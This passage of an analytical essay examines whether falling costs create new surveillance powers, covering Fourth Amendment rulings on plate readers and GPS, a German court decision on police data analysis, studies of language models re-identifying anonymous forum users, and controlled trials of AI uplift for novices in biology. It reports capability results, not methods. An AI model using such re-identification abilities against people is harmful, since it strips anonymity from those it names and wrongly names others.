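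Trial judges already disagree. On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out plate-reader evidence in a methamphetamine case. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that she relied heavily on *Chatrie*. A deputy had looked up a passing car, apparently just because it had a California plate, and received a month of data with more than fifty sightings in several states. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis saw only separate snapshots of a car on public roads and refused to speculate about what the network might become.

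Neither judge's position fits *Chatrie* perfectly. Lewis stressed that the system collects only "a small amount of information", which is close to the argument that Kagan rejected. But he also noted that the system records drivers only when they pass a camera, which affects how complete the database is. Fifty sightings a month is fewer than two a day, whereas Location History took fifty readings in under two hours. Flock Safety, which makes the cameras, stresses in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that Google's records followed people into their homes.

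Hill's better argument is that officers can look up any driver's past movements over a very wide area without having suspected him beforehand. In May 2025, for example, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras across the country for one woman. The network lets police look back in time in the way that worried Kagan, but so far there are large gaps between its cameras.

In a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Kerr argued that courts could coherently treat the use of plate readers on public roads as always a search or never one, but he doubts that judges can find a comfortable rule in between. He objected that if the answer depended on the number of cameras, a police department could install just fewer than the limit. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, is more confident and reads the recent cases as a sign that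 warrantless use is unconstitutional. Kerr's objection to counting cameras closely resembles Kagan's objection to counting hours. Kagan did not have to address the problem Kerr raises because Google's database was nearly complete.

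## Can a fall in cost alone create a new power?

If judges can't find a natural number of hours or cameras at which surveillance becomes a search, they could look at its price instead. Justice Alito came close to doing so in *Jones*, which concerned four weeks of GPS tracking. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for that long would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so only an unusually important investigation could have justified it. GPS made it "relatively easy and cheap". The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. In *Chatrie*, it added that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government.

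### A limit that needed no statute

A police force with a fixed budget has to choose whom to follow. If following one suspect for a month takes a whole team, the force may do it for a suspected bomber but not for a suspected shoplifter. Most people can therefore drive around unobserved even if no law protects them. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, take this idea from Harry Surden, a law professor who calls such protections structural rights. High cost limits surveillance much as a legal prohibition would, but that limit can disappear as soon as somebody invents a cheaper method. Surden advises policymakers to add a legal restriction when a practical one disappears.

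The old limit was crude. It did not require the police to have any evidence, so it gave little protection to anyone a well-funded agency badly wanted to watch.

Bankston, who worked on technology policy at the New America Foundation, and Soltani, an independent privacy researcher, wanted to quantify Alito's argument. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani traces the idea to a congressional hearing at which Representative Gowdy asked how GPS tracking differed from following someone on the street. Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb, that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the surveillance would cost without it.

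### The price of following one car

They calculated that an FBI agent's pay and benefits came to about $131,000 a year, or $50 an hour. One agent can easily lose a suspect or be recognised, so they assumed that secret pursuit takes five agents, who surround the suspect and hand over to one another. Each car adds about $5 an hour. With a beeper, the team needs only two agents in one car, but fitting and removing the device adds $200 of labour. A GPS tracker needs the same $200 of labour and a $40 monthly service fee, but nobody has to follow it, so it costs $240 whether the police use it for a day or for four weeks.

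| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over one week | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, one agent each | $275 | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper | $113.33 | $106.19 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
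| GPS tracker | $10.00 | $1.43 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, through AT&T | $5.21 | $1.64 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone, through Sprint | $1.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $30 |

The phone figures are what the companies charged the police for live tracking in 2009. The estimates leave out the price of equipment, which the police can reuse, and the time it takes to read the data afterwards.

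Over 28 days, pursuit with five cars costs 2.6 times as much as following a beeper, well short of the tenfold mark. This fits *Knotts*, where the Court found no search. Over the same period, following a beeper costs 295 times as much as GPS tracking, and pursuit with five cars costs 770 times as much. These ratios fit the view of the five justices in *Jones* that long-term GPS tracking invaded privacy.

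The beeper in *Karo* saved no more money than the one in *Knotts*, but the Court held that its use was a search because it revealed something inside a house. Bankston and Soltani accept this as a separate reason for protection and apply it to the "Stingray", a device that imitates a phone mast to locate nearby phones. Using one still takes two agents and a car, at $105 an hour, so it fails the cost test, but it could invade privacy inside a home.

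*Carpenter* is a better test of the rule because the decision came four years after the rule was published and could not have shaped it. A week of live phone tracking cost between $30 and $700, depending on the phone company, compared with $17,840 for tracking with a beeper. Even the highest phone price was about 25 times lower. The rule gives the right result, although these prices are for live tracking and *Carpenter* concerned stored records.

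### How much depends on the number ten

Bankston and Soltani chose the threshold of ten after looking at the cases. For 28 days of tracking, any threshold from three to 290 would have separated the beeper from the GPS tracker just as well. They admit that the choice is "somewhat arbitrary" but defend it as a clear benchmark that judges can apply easily.

The choice matters little over a month of tracking but a great deal over an afternoon. The GPS tracker costs a flat $240, so its advantage grows the longer the tracking lasts. The four-hour figures below apply the same assumptions to a shorter period.

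| Length of tracking | Cost of five cars, as a multiple of GPS | Cost of a beeper, as a multiple of GPS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 day | 27.5 | 11.3 |
| 1 week | 192.5 | 74.3 |
| 28 days | 770 | 295 |

GPS tracking becomes ten times cheaper than using five cars after about nine hours, and ten times cheaper than using a beeper after about 21 hours. The rule therefore includes a time limit, even though it seems to be only about money.

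Phone tracking gives stranger results. Bankston and Soltani conclude that it should count as a search for any length of time, but the shortest period they price is a day. Two hours of pursuit with five cars would cost $550. At the 2009 prices, the police would have paid Sprint $30, T-Mobile $100 or AT&T $125. The tracking would be a search of the Sprint customer but not of the other two, because only Sprint's price was below $55, a tenth of the cost of the pursuit. In *Chatrie*, the price of the two hours of location data made no difference to the Court.

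The number of agents needed can also change the result. If one agent could both drive and operate the beeper's receiver, a day of beeper tracking would cost $1,520, about six times as much as GPS, and a day of GPS tracking would no longer count as a search. Over 28 days, the beeper would still cost 155 times as much as GPS. If an agent spent 40 hours reading the 2,000 pages of data that Jones's tracker produced, GPS tracking would cost $2,240, more than nine times the original estimate. Pursuit with five cars would still cost 82 times that revised cost.

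The hardest choice is which older method to use for comparison. Bankston and Soltani compare GPS with beepers, in their view the previous generation of technology. If they compared phone tracking with GPS, phone tracking would not be a search, because Sprint's price for 28 days was only eight times lower than the cost of GPS, and the other two companies charged more than GPS cost. They avoid this result by placing GPS and phone tracking in the same generation, but they give no general test for when a new generation begins. Without such a test, three successive inventions could each cut the cost to a fifth, making surveillance 125 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

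An hourly price also leaves out the chance of success. According to the table, using one car to follow a suspect costs slightly more with a beeper than without one. The police in *Knotts* used a beeper anyway, and it let them find the drum after they had lost the driver and the signal.

The authors anticipate some of these objections. They present the rule as a supplement to the existing privacy test, accept that their assumptions "can and should be questioned", and invite other ways of using cost. They apply the rule only to location tracking, though they hope it will be useful elsewhere. It would conflict with at least one decision about cameras. In *Tuggle*, the judges found that watching a house with pole cameras for 18 months was not a search. One agent watching for that long would cost roughly $660,000, so the cameras would have failed the rule unless they cost more than a tenth of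 that, about $66,000, to run.

Another objection is that the Court in *Knotts* refused to equate police efficiency with a constitutional violation. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome ordinary improvements in efficiency, but not radical increases in police power without new legal limits. They add that judges can check costs, whereas most people can only guess how often the police use a particular technique. This is an advantage over Alito's approach, which relied on what society expects. The difference in cost for a month of tracking is so large that no plausible change in the assumptions would matter, but for a few hours of tracking the rule is too sensitive to those assumptions to settle a constitutional question.

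### Restoring an earlier balance

Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, gives a broader explanation of why judges react to cheaper tools. He imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor the police have any technology. Officers may watch people in public but ordinarily need a warrant to search a home, and these rules set the initial level of police power. New tools then change that level, either by making new tasks possible or by letting people do old ones "more easily or cheaply". Kerr treats both effects the same way. He argues that if police power changes enough, judges tighten or loosen the rules to restore roughly the earlier level.

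His theory also explains why courts sometimes reduce protection, which the tenfold rule does not cover. Before cars, smugglers usually had to carry their goods on foot or by wagon, slowly and more or less in view. During Prohibition, bootleggers could lock liquor in a car and drive off as fast as a train. Judges feared the law would become unenforceable if officers needed a warrant for every car. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed officers to search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause.

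Kerr sees the same process in *Knotts* and *Karo*, which together left the police with much the same powers they had without beepers. He claims that judges try to restore the balance, but not that they succeed, because crime rates and police budgets also change. He advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology has stabilized before ruling on it.

In *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011), Vanderbilt law professor Christopher Slobogin objects that Kerr's theory does not determine which past balance judges should restore. Justice Scalia aimed to preserve eighteenth-century privacy in *Kyllo*, where police had scanned a house with a heat camera. Slobogin replies that eighteenth-century houses had fires, and anyone on the road could see the smoke and work out which part of the house was warm, so by that standard Scalia should have allowed the scan. Slobogin also doubts that *Knotts*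 preserved any eighteenth-century balance, because colonial officers would have needed superhuman abilities or hundreds of colleagues to follow travellers continuously for months. He predicted that Kerr's theory would fit *Jones* whichever side won.

In *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012), Kerr replied that judges can use any time before the technology changed as the reference point and need not go back to the eighteenth century. He found equilibrium-adjustment in all three main opinions in *Jones*. In his reading, Scalia tried to preserve the privacy people had in 1791, Alito the privacy they had before computers, and Sotomayor the privacy they had before the digital age. Kerr conceded that judges can choose different reference points and reach different results, but thought it unrealistic to expect more from a theory that covers thousands of decisions.

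This answers the charge that he wants to return to eighteenth-century law, but not Slobogin's main criticism. The theory describes what judges are trying to do much better than it predicts what they will decide. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr as calling equilibrium-adjustment the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology", based on *Carpenter* and *Riley v. California* (2014), which required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Yet Alito, whose argument about cost had helped the majority in *Carpenter*, dissented in both that case and *Chatrie*, where he listed "costliness" as just one of nine features of a technology that the Court had considered, along with precision and intrusiveness.

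Paul Ohm has suggested a more direct measure of police power, the average time it takes to solve a crime. He proposes that this should stay as long as it was in the past, and that the police should have to produce statistics on how a new tool affects their investigations. This would measure what the police achieve rather than what they spend, but somebody would still have to choose which past period to use for comparison.

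### What the savings buy

After *Jones*, the FBI said it had to obtain warrants for about 3,000 GPS trackers or switch them off. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following that many people at once without trackers would require 15,000 agents on duty at all times. The FBI would need about 50,000 agents to maintain that coverage if each worked 50 hours a week, but it had only 13,785 special agents.

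The FBI could always have followed any one of these people, so for a single suspect the tracker only saved money. But its agents could not have followed all 3,000, even if they had dropped everything else. Following them would have cost $275 an hour each, or almost $20 million a day. A fall in cost alone can therefore create a new power if an agency uses the savings to watch more people, and at this scale the result is close to being new in kind.

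Requiring a warrant limits tracking differently than high costs did. If a warrant application takes an agent ten hours, at a cost of $500, 28 days of GPS tracking would cost $740 in total, and pursuit with five cars would still cost about 250 times as much. The police could therefore track many people for offences too minor to have justified a pursuit team, as long as they had enough evidence for each warrant. But the requirement also protects people the police have no evidence against, which high costs never reliably did.

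A large saving shows that a practical limit has disappeared, but it doesn't show how much harm will follow. A GPS tracker costs $240 whether the driver visits a cancer clinic or goes to work. A computer that checks number plates against a list of stolen cars may cost far less than a tenth as much as a clerk, but it reveals almost nothing about honest drivers. The beeper in *Karo* reduced the cost of pursuit by only about 60 percent, yet it revealed what was inside a home.

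The harm also depends on how the police use the savings. Tracking one suspect for 28 days with GPS instead of five cars saves $184,560. That would pay for tracking another 769 people, but if the police spend it on something other than surveillance, nobody else loses any privacy. OpenAI's rules similarly treat the severity of a harm as a separate question from whether a lower price makes it "net new".

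## Is AI analysis of data already collected a new surveillance power?

A GPS tracker gives the police new information. Software that searches last month's street footage uses recordings they already have, but it may let them find things that no team of officers would have had time to look for. If high costs once protected people by limiting how many of them an agency could follow, the cost of reviewing recordings protected them too. American judges have said much less about the cost of review.

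### Why the law concentrates on collection

Police collect information when they film a street or demand phone records, and analyse it when they draw conclusions from what they already have. The Fourth Amendment cases mostly regulate collection. In *Kyllo*, the heat-camera case, justices on both sides agreed that drawing an inference is not a search. In *Chatrie*, the majority treated acquiring Google's records as the search, and only Justice Gorsuch treated examining them as a further search.

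A police force that obtains data lawfully can therefore do almost anything with it. Officers generally need no warrant to film a public street, and no Supreme Court decision clearly requires one to sort the footage by face, clothing or car with software. Police can also buy records. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, they used legal orders to make companies hand records over, but an agency that buys them from a data broker (a company that trades in personal information) compels nobody. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such a purchase is a search. If it isn't, later analysis of the records may also go unreviewed.

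One sensible reason for leaving analysis alone is that detectives draw conclusions all day, and no judge could approve each one in advance. But this approach developed when analysis meant a person reading files, and some judges doubt that it will remain workable as software improves. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes a trial judge who wrote that linking licence-plate cameras into a larger network, or enhancing their images with AI, might at some point become too intrusive, and asked, "But when?" An appeals court that allowed a pole camera also warned that combining one with facial recognition or automated tracking might raise further concerns.

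### Inside a real-time crime centre

A real-time crime centre is a police control room that brings together camera feeds, plate readers, gunshot sensors and emergency calls. Chicago has more than 32,000 linked cameras. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, by law professor Andrew Ferguson (2025), describes how police can add *video analytics*, software that turns footage into searchable data. The software separates each frame into objects, using patterns it learned from labelled pictures. It might record a man, a red shirt, a direction of travel, a time and a street corner. Officers can then search these descriptions instead of watching the footage.

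Police use the software in three ways. On a "virtual patrol", an officer watches live feeds while the program catalogues everything in view. After a crime, an officer can ask for every white van or red hat near the scene and follow one of them backwards from camera to camera. After the actor Jussie Smollett reported an assault, Chicago detectives used public and private cameras in this way to find out where two men had come from. The software can also send an alert about something unusual, such as movement in an empty park at 2 a.m. or a lorry on a riverbank where people dump waste. Alerts are still uncommon across whole cities, because programmers can't easily define what is unusual there, and a program may mistake a game of tackle football for a fight.

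### Could an officer have watched the same footage?

Ferguson argues that running this software on a citywide network is a search. He accepts that an officer who watches a man in a red shirt on a live screen is probably not conducting a search, because the officer could have watched him from the street. But the software also stores descriptions of the man and everyone else who passed a camera, often for weeks or months. Ferguson argues that people in public expect strangers to glance at them but have not agreed to let a police database sort and track them. He therefore thinks the older cases about public places don't settle whether using the software is a search.

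He then turns to *Jones* and *Carpenter*, where justices objected to long-term tracking even in public. Video can reveal more than phone records, since it shows what people are doing as well as where they are. He derives seven warning signs from such cases: a system tracks movement, is hard to avoid, can target anyone without a judge's approval, lets police examine past activity, combines separate facts, discourages people from associating freely, and exceeds what human officers could do. Citywide video analytics has nearly all of them.

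He concludes that police might have to switch the software off altogether. By the time officers have grounds to look for a robber in a red shirt, it has already catalogued everyone else, so no warrant could come early enough.

The opposing argument is that the software only saves time, because an officer could have watched the same footage. Detectives have rewound security tapes for decades, *Knotts* allowed police to enhance their senses with technology in public, and *Carpenter* did not call conventional security cameras into question.

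In a small search, AI analysis only saves police time. If someone robs a shop at Fourth and Main at 2 p.m., one officer can watch the film from that corner in an hour. But 32,000 cameras recording around the clock produce 768,000 hours of film a day, and watching it all once would take 96,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. No city could have searched a month of such film for every red shirt, so at that scale the capability is, for practical purposes, new in kind.

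Ferguson goes too far when he treats the software as conducting a search at every moment. He bases this partly on the claim that it compares each new image with the pictures used to train it. But a trained neural network, the usual method today, applies numerical patterns it has already learned and does not look at those pictures again. Police would learn nothing about a passing man from a program that labelled him and immediately deleted the label. The power comes from keeping the labels and making them searchable, which suggests a narrower rule requiring officers to get a warrant before looking up someone's past movements across the network. Ferguson would object that this rule leaves the original cataloguing unregulated. He concedes that an alert about one lorry on one riverbank is less intrusive, and that judges would have to decide whether to assess the single alert or the whole system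 behind it.

*Chatrie*, decided after he wrote, supports his argument in one respect, because the majority considered the size of Google's database as well as the two hours of data that the police took. But Google held that database, so the justices could identify when the police acquired data from it. When a police crime centre records its own footage, the police already have the footage before an officer queries it. A court would have to treat either the query or the recording itself as the search, and *Carpenter* seemed to allow such recording.

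### The German answer

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this question on 16 February 2023, when it ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search across them to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse did so thousands of times a year, through a platform called hessenDATA, while Hamburg had not yet used its power. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the judges held that such processing interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data the police put through it. This is broadly a person's right to decide how others use their personal data.

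An interference can be lawful in Germany if the state justifies it, and a more severe interference needs a stronger justification. Severity depends partly on how the police first obtained the data, with stricter rules for material from bugged homes or hacked computers. The judges added that analysis can itself do further harm, because linking records may reveal things that no single record contained and nearly produce a full profile of a person.

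According to the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the severity of an interference depends on the type and amount of data, the uses the law permits, the risk of abuse and the method of analysis. Analysis is more intrusive if it produces broader and deeper knowledge about people, makes more mistakes, is more likely to discriminate, or links facts in ways that are hard to retrace. The legal conditions depend on how severe the interference is.

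| What the law allows the analysis to do | What can justify it |
|---|---|
| Reveal no more about people than officers could realistically have learned by hand, only more slowly | Keeping to the rules on the purposes for which police collected the data may be enough |
| Interfere with people's rights less severely | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a lower threshold of danger if the interests are especially important |
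| Interfere severely, for example by building detailed profiles from unlimited data | An identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty |

Both laws failed because they placed almost no limits on the data or methods, and their wording allowed self-learning AI and predictions about who might be dangerous. Unlimited analysis was still technically impossible, but the judges assessed what the laws permitted. They struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, under strict conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

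The first row of the table makes the same distinction as the one between a cheaper capability and a new one, and the word "realistically" prevents the state from counting officers it doesn't have. A detective who uses software to search one shop's footage would probably fall in that row, but one who searches a month of footage from a whole city would not. This seems better than asking only whether something is a search, because it can restrict powerful analysis without prohibiting modest uses. Its weakness is that somebody has to estimate what officers could have found by hand.

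### Putting names to anonymous writing

Recent experiments show how much AI can find through *re-identification*, which means working out who an anonymous record describes. Most of these experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can now search the web on their own.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked a model to find the person. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) had a model look for the research that scientists described in interviews Anthropic had published with some details removed. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified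 themselves on Reddit, so the correct identities were known.

| Experiment | Material | Success | Cost or time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum profiles | 67% identified; 90% of the names given were right | $1 to $4 |
| Li | 24 interviews that mentioned published work | 25% matched to a specific publication | Under $0.50 and about 4 minutes per attempt |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | 47% to 48% identified by the five best set-ups | 41 to 258 seconds on average |

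These rates are probably higher than a snooper would achieve with ordinary anonymous accounts because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who advertise their identity tend to leave more traces. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found consistent matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent, and had no list of true identities to check them against. Success also varied widely by occupation. In the artificial interviews, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors.

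Mistakes become more common when most accounts belong to people the model can't find. Suppose the police run a model on 10,000 accounts and only 100 belong to people it could find. At the rates in the forum experiment, it would name 67 of them correctly and seven wrongly. If it also guessed a name for just 1 percent of the other 9,900, it would name 99 more people wrongly, so only 67 of its 173 names would be right. The police could reduce these mistakes by accepting only the most confident answers, but they would identify fewer people. In a separate test on Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could keep 90 percent of its answers correct even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9 percent of the people who had one.

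Models can also connect scattered records. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 two of a Netflix customer's film ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked it to pick out that customer's record from 1,000. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for a method that experts designed in the 2000s. With eight ratings, both succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so the model's advantage there was needing only plain instructions. In another test, a model with web access identified ten people from 40 old AOL search histories, which the researchers had chosen because the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up in them.

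### Could human investigators do the same?

A skilled investigator could probably do the same task as the models that Lermen and colleagues tested, but nobody appears to have measured how often one would succeed. Lermen and colleagues say that their models relied on the same clues such an investigator would notice, and that the main change is in cost. They estimate that a dedicated investigator could need hours for each profile, but they did not report a success rate for people given the same task.

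The closest measured comparison is older and concerns personal details instead of names. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), people worked out facts such as age, income and location from 520 Reddit profiles, which took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile. The best model's first guess matched the human answers up to 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time. Because those answers served as the answer key, the experiment could not show whether the model was more accurate than people.

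As a rough estimate, suppose an investigator needs four hours per account and costs $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent. Each attempt then costs $200, compared with $1 to $4 in the forum experiment. Trying to name the owners of 100,000 accounts would cost $20 million and occupy 200 investigators for a year, while a model would do it for $100,000 to $400,000. The model makes an existing capability cheaper for a police force with one suspect, but it may give a stalker with no investigative skill a new one. A rich state could always have hired the 200 investigators, so even the mass search is not strictly new, but very few organisations would have paid for it.

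### What "all lawful purposes" permits

The difference between collecting data and analysing it also matters to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute was reportedly partly about Anthropic's efforts to stop the government from using its AI for mass domestic surveillance. The company was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the military but not to allow that use, while the department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

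These positions conflict only if some mass surveillance is lawful. If an agency may buy location and browsing records without a warrant, and no other rule restricts what it does with them, it could lawfully use a model to assemble them into a profile of every citizen. The department's condition would allow that, but Anthropic's would not. Wanting this freedom doesn't show that the department planned to build such profiles, and there is a good argument that legislators and judges, not a supplier, should decide what a government may do. That argument is weaker where they have not yet decided, as with most analysis of data the government already holds. Congress could settle the matter by statute. It passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect messages and records held by technology companies, and the act restricts access to them.

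## What do controlled trials show about AI uplift in biology?

The experiments on anonymous accounts mostly tested what a model could do by itself. Chatbots can't do lab work, so for biological weapons it is more useful to measure what people can do with a model's help. The most reliable way is a *randomised controlled trial*. Researchers recruit similar people, randomly give them either the internet alone or the internet plus AI, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally talented and motivated, so a gap too big to be luck is probably due to the AI.

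### How to measure the gap

For safety, the percentage-point difference between two groups' success rates is usually more informative than the ratio, because it measures how many more people in every hundred can do the task with AI. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed with the internet alone while 20 succeed with AI. The success rate is ten percentage points higher with AI, and twice as high. If the numbers were 1 and 2, the rate would still double, but AI would have helped about one extra person instead of ten. If they were 50 and 60, the difference would again be ten points, but the ratio would be only 1.2.

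Some researchers report an *odds ratio*, which compares the number of successes per failure in each group. It is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare but can be much larger when success is common. If the success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, success is 1.8 times as likely, but the odds ratio is nine.

A ratio of success rates can't be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds. If 5 of 100 people succeed with AI and 0 of 100 succeed without it, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Statisticians sometimes add half a success to each group, which gives a ratio of 11, but adding a whole success gives 6, so the answer depends mostly on the correction. This is a problem because a newly reachable capability might produce a result like 5 to 0. The difference of five percentage points is still meaningful, but a zero in the control group doesn't prove that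 the task was impossible without AI. If 3 percent of people could do it unaided, a group of 100 would have about a 5 percent chance of containing nobody who succeeded.

AI may also speed up an existing capability, saving people time without changing how many succeed. A trial's deadline can make this look like a new capability. Someone who would need nine weeks without AI fails an eight-week trial, but succeeds if AI saves them two weeks. When very few people finish, researchers can instead compare how far each group got. Such progress is useful to know about, but completing nine of ten steps doesn't achieve the outcome.

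### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND studied whether AI helped people write plans for biological attacks. They found no statistically significant benefit, meaning that any improvement was small enough to be due to chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence about practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of a workflow for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made a dangerous virus.

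The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who marked the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

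Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6 percent), completed all three core tasks. The internet group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, but the data are compatible with AI lowering the rate by as much as 9.9 points or raising it by as much as 6.9. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a range from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared slightly helpful.

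The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it cannot rule out that AI doubled the odds of completing the workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling.

Five people finished without AI, so some novices could already complete the workflow if they had a supplied laboratory and eight weeks. AI therefore did not make the workflow newly possible for novices in general. The trial could not show whether AI made it possible for a few individuals, because nobody attempted the workflow both with and without AI.

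The results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five, with the clearest gain in growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. AI made the task faster, and it may have enabled some people to do it who otherwise couldn't, but more of the internet group might have succeeded with another two weeks.

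People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but these are not 21 independent findings, because a person has to pass the early steps to reach the later ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the best reading of this evidence, but the trial does not establish one.

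### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Success in all three core tasks | Internet alone | Internet plus AI |
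|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Of the forecasters, virologists overestimated novices the most, perhaps because experts forget how hard they once found the work. The typical forecaster expected AI to add 15 points, which is well outside the range compatible with the data.

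The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent when they learned the results. They said that if 25 percent of novices in a later trial succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The risk would roughly double, rather than rise fivefold like the success rate, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

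### A large gain on the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reported a much more worrying result. The researchers gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks to do on a computer. Most were hard questions about laboratory work, and a few involved programming or a long design exercise. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, and the researchers describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87.

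That figure is an odds ratio. With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. That is still a large improvement, but the novices using AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with experts on four question sets, and novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, novices with AI scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts and 5 percent for novices without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that AI can help a novice perform as well as an expert working under those limits, but it doesn't show that the novice knows as much as the expert.

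The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people with no scientific background answered most of the question sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. Alternating lets the researchers compare each person with themselves, but with only ten people, one unusually able participant can affect the result. The gain is too large and too consistent for that to explain all of it.

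The exception was the long virology exercise, in which people with AI scored 53 percent and those without it 58 percent. Everyone had received the scientific paper the exercise was based on. The researchers suspect this removed much of the benefit of AI, because nobody had to find the paper.

AI let some novices find correct answers that experts could already work out. Without AI, these novices mostly could not find them, even with the internet and plenty of time. Having the answers did not put a pathogen within their reach.

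### Why both results can be true

The usual explanation is that biology depends on practical skills that people learn by doing. A beginner may not recognise healthy cells even after a model has described them in text. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports this view. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that also supports it. In an early version of the experiment, a model kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment did not have. Such an error can waste an afternoon in a laboratory, though it would lose only one mark on a test.

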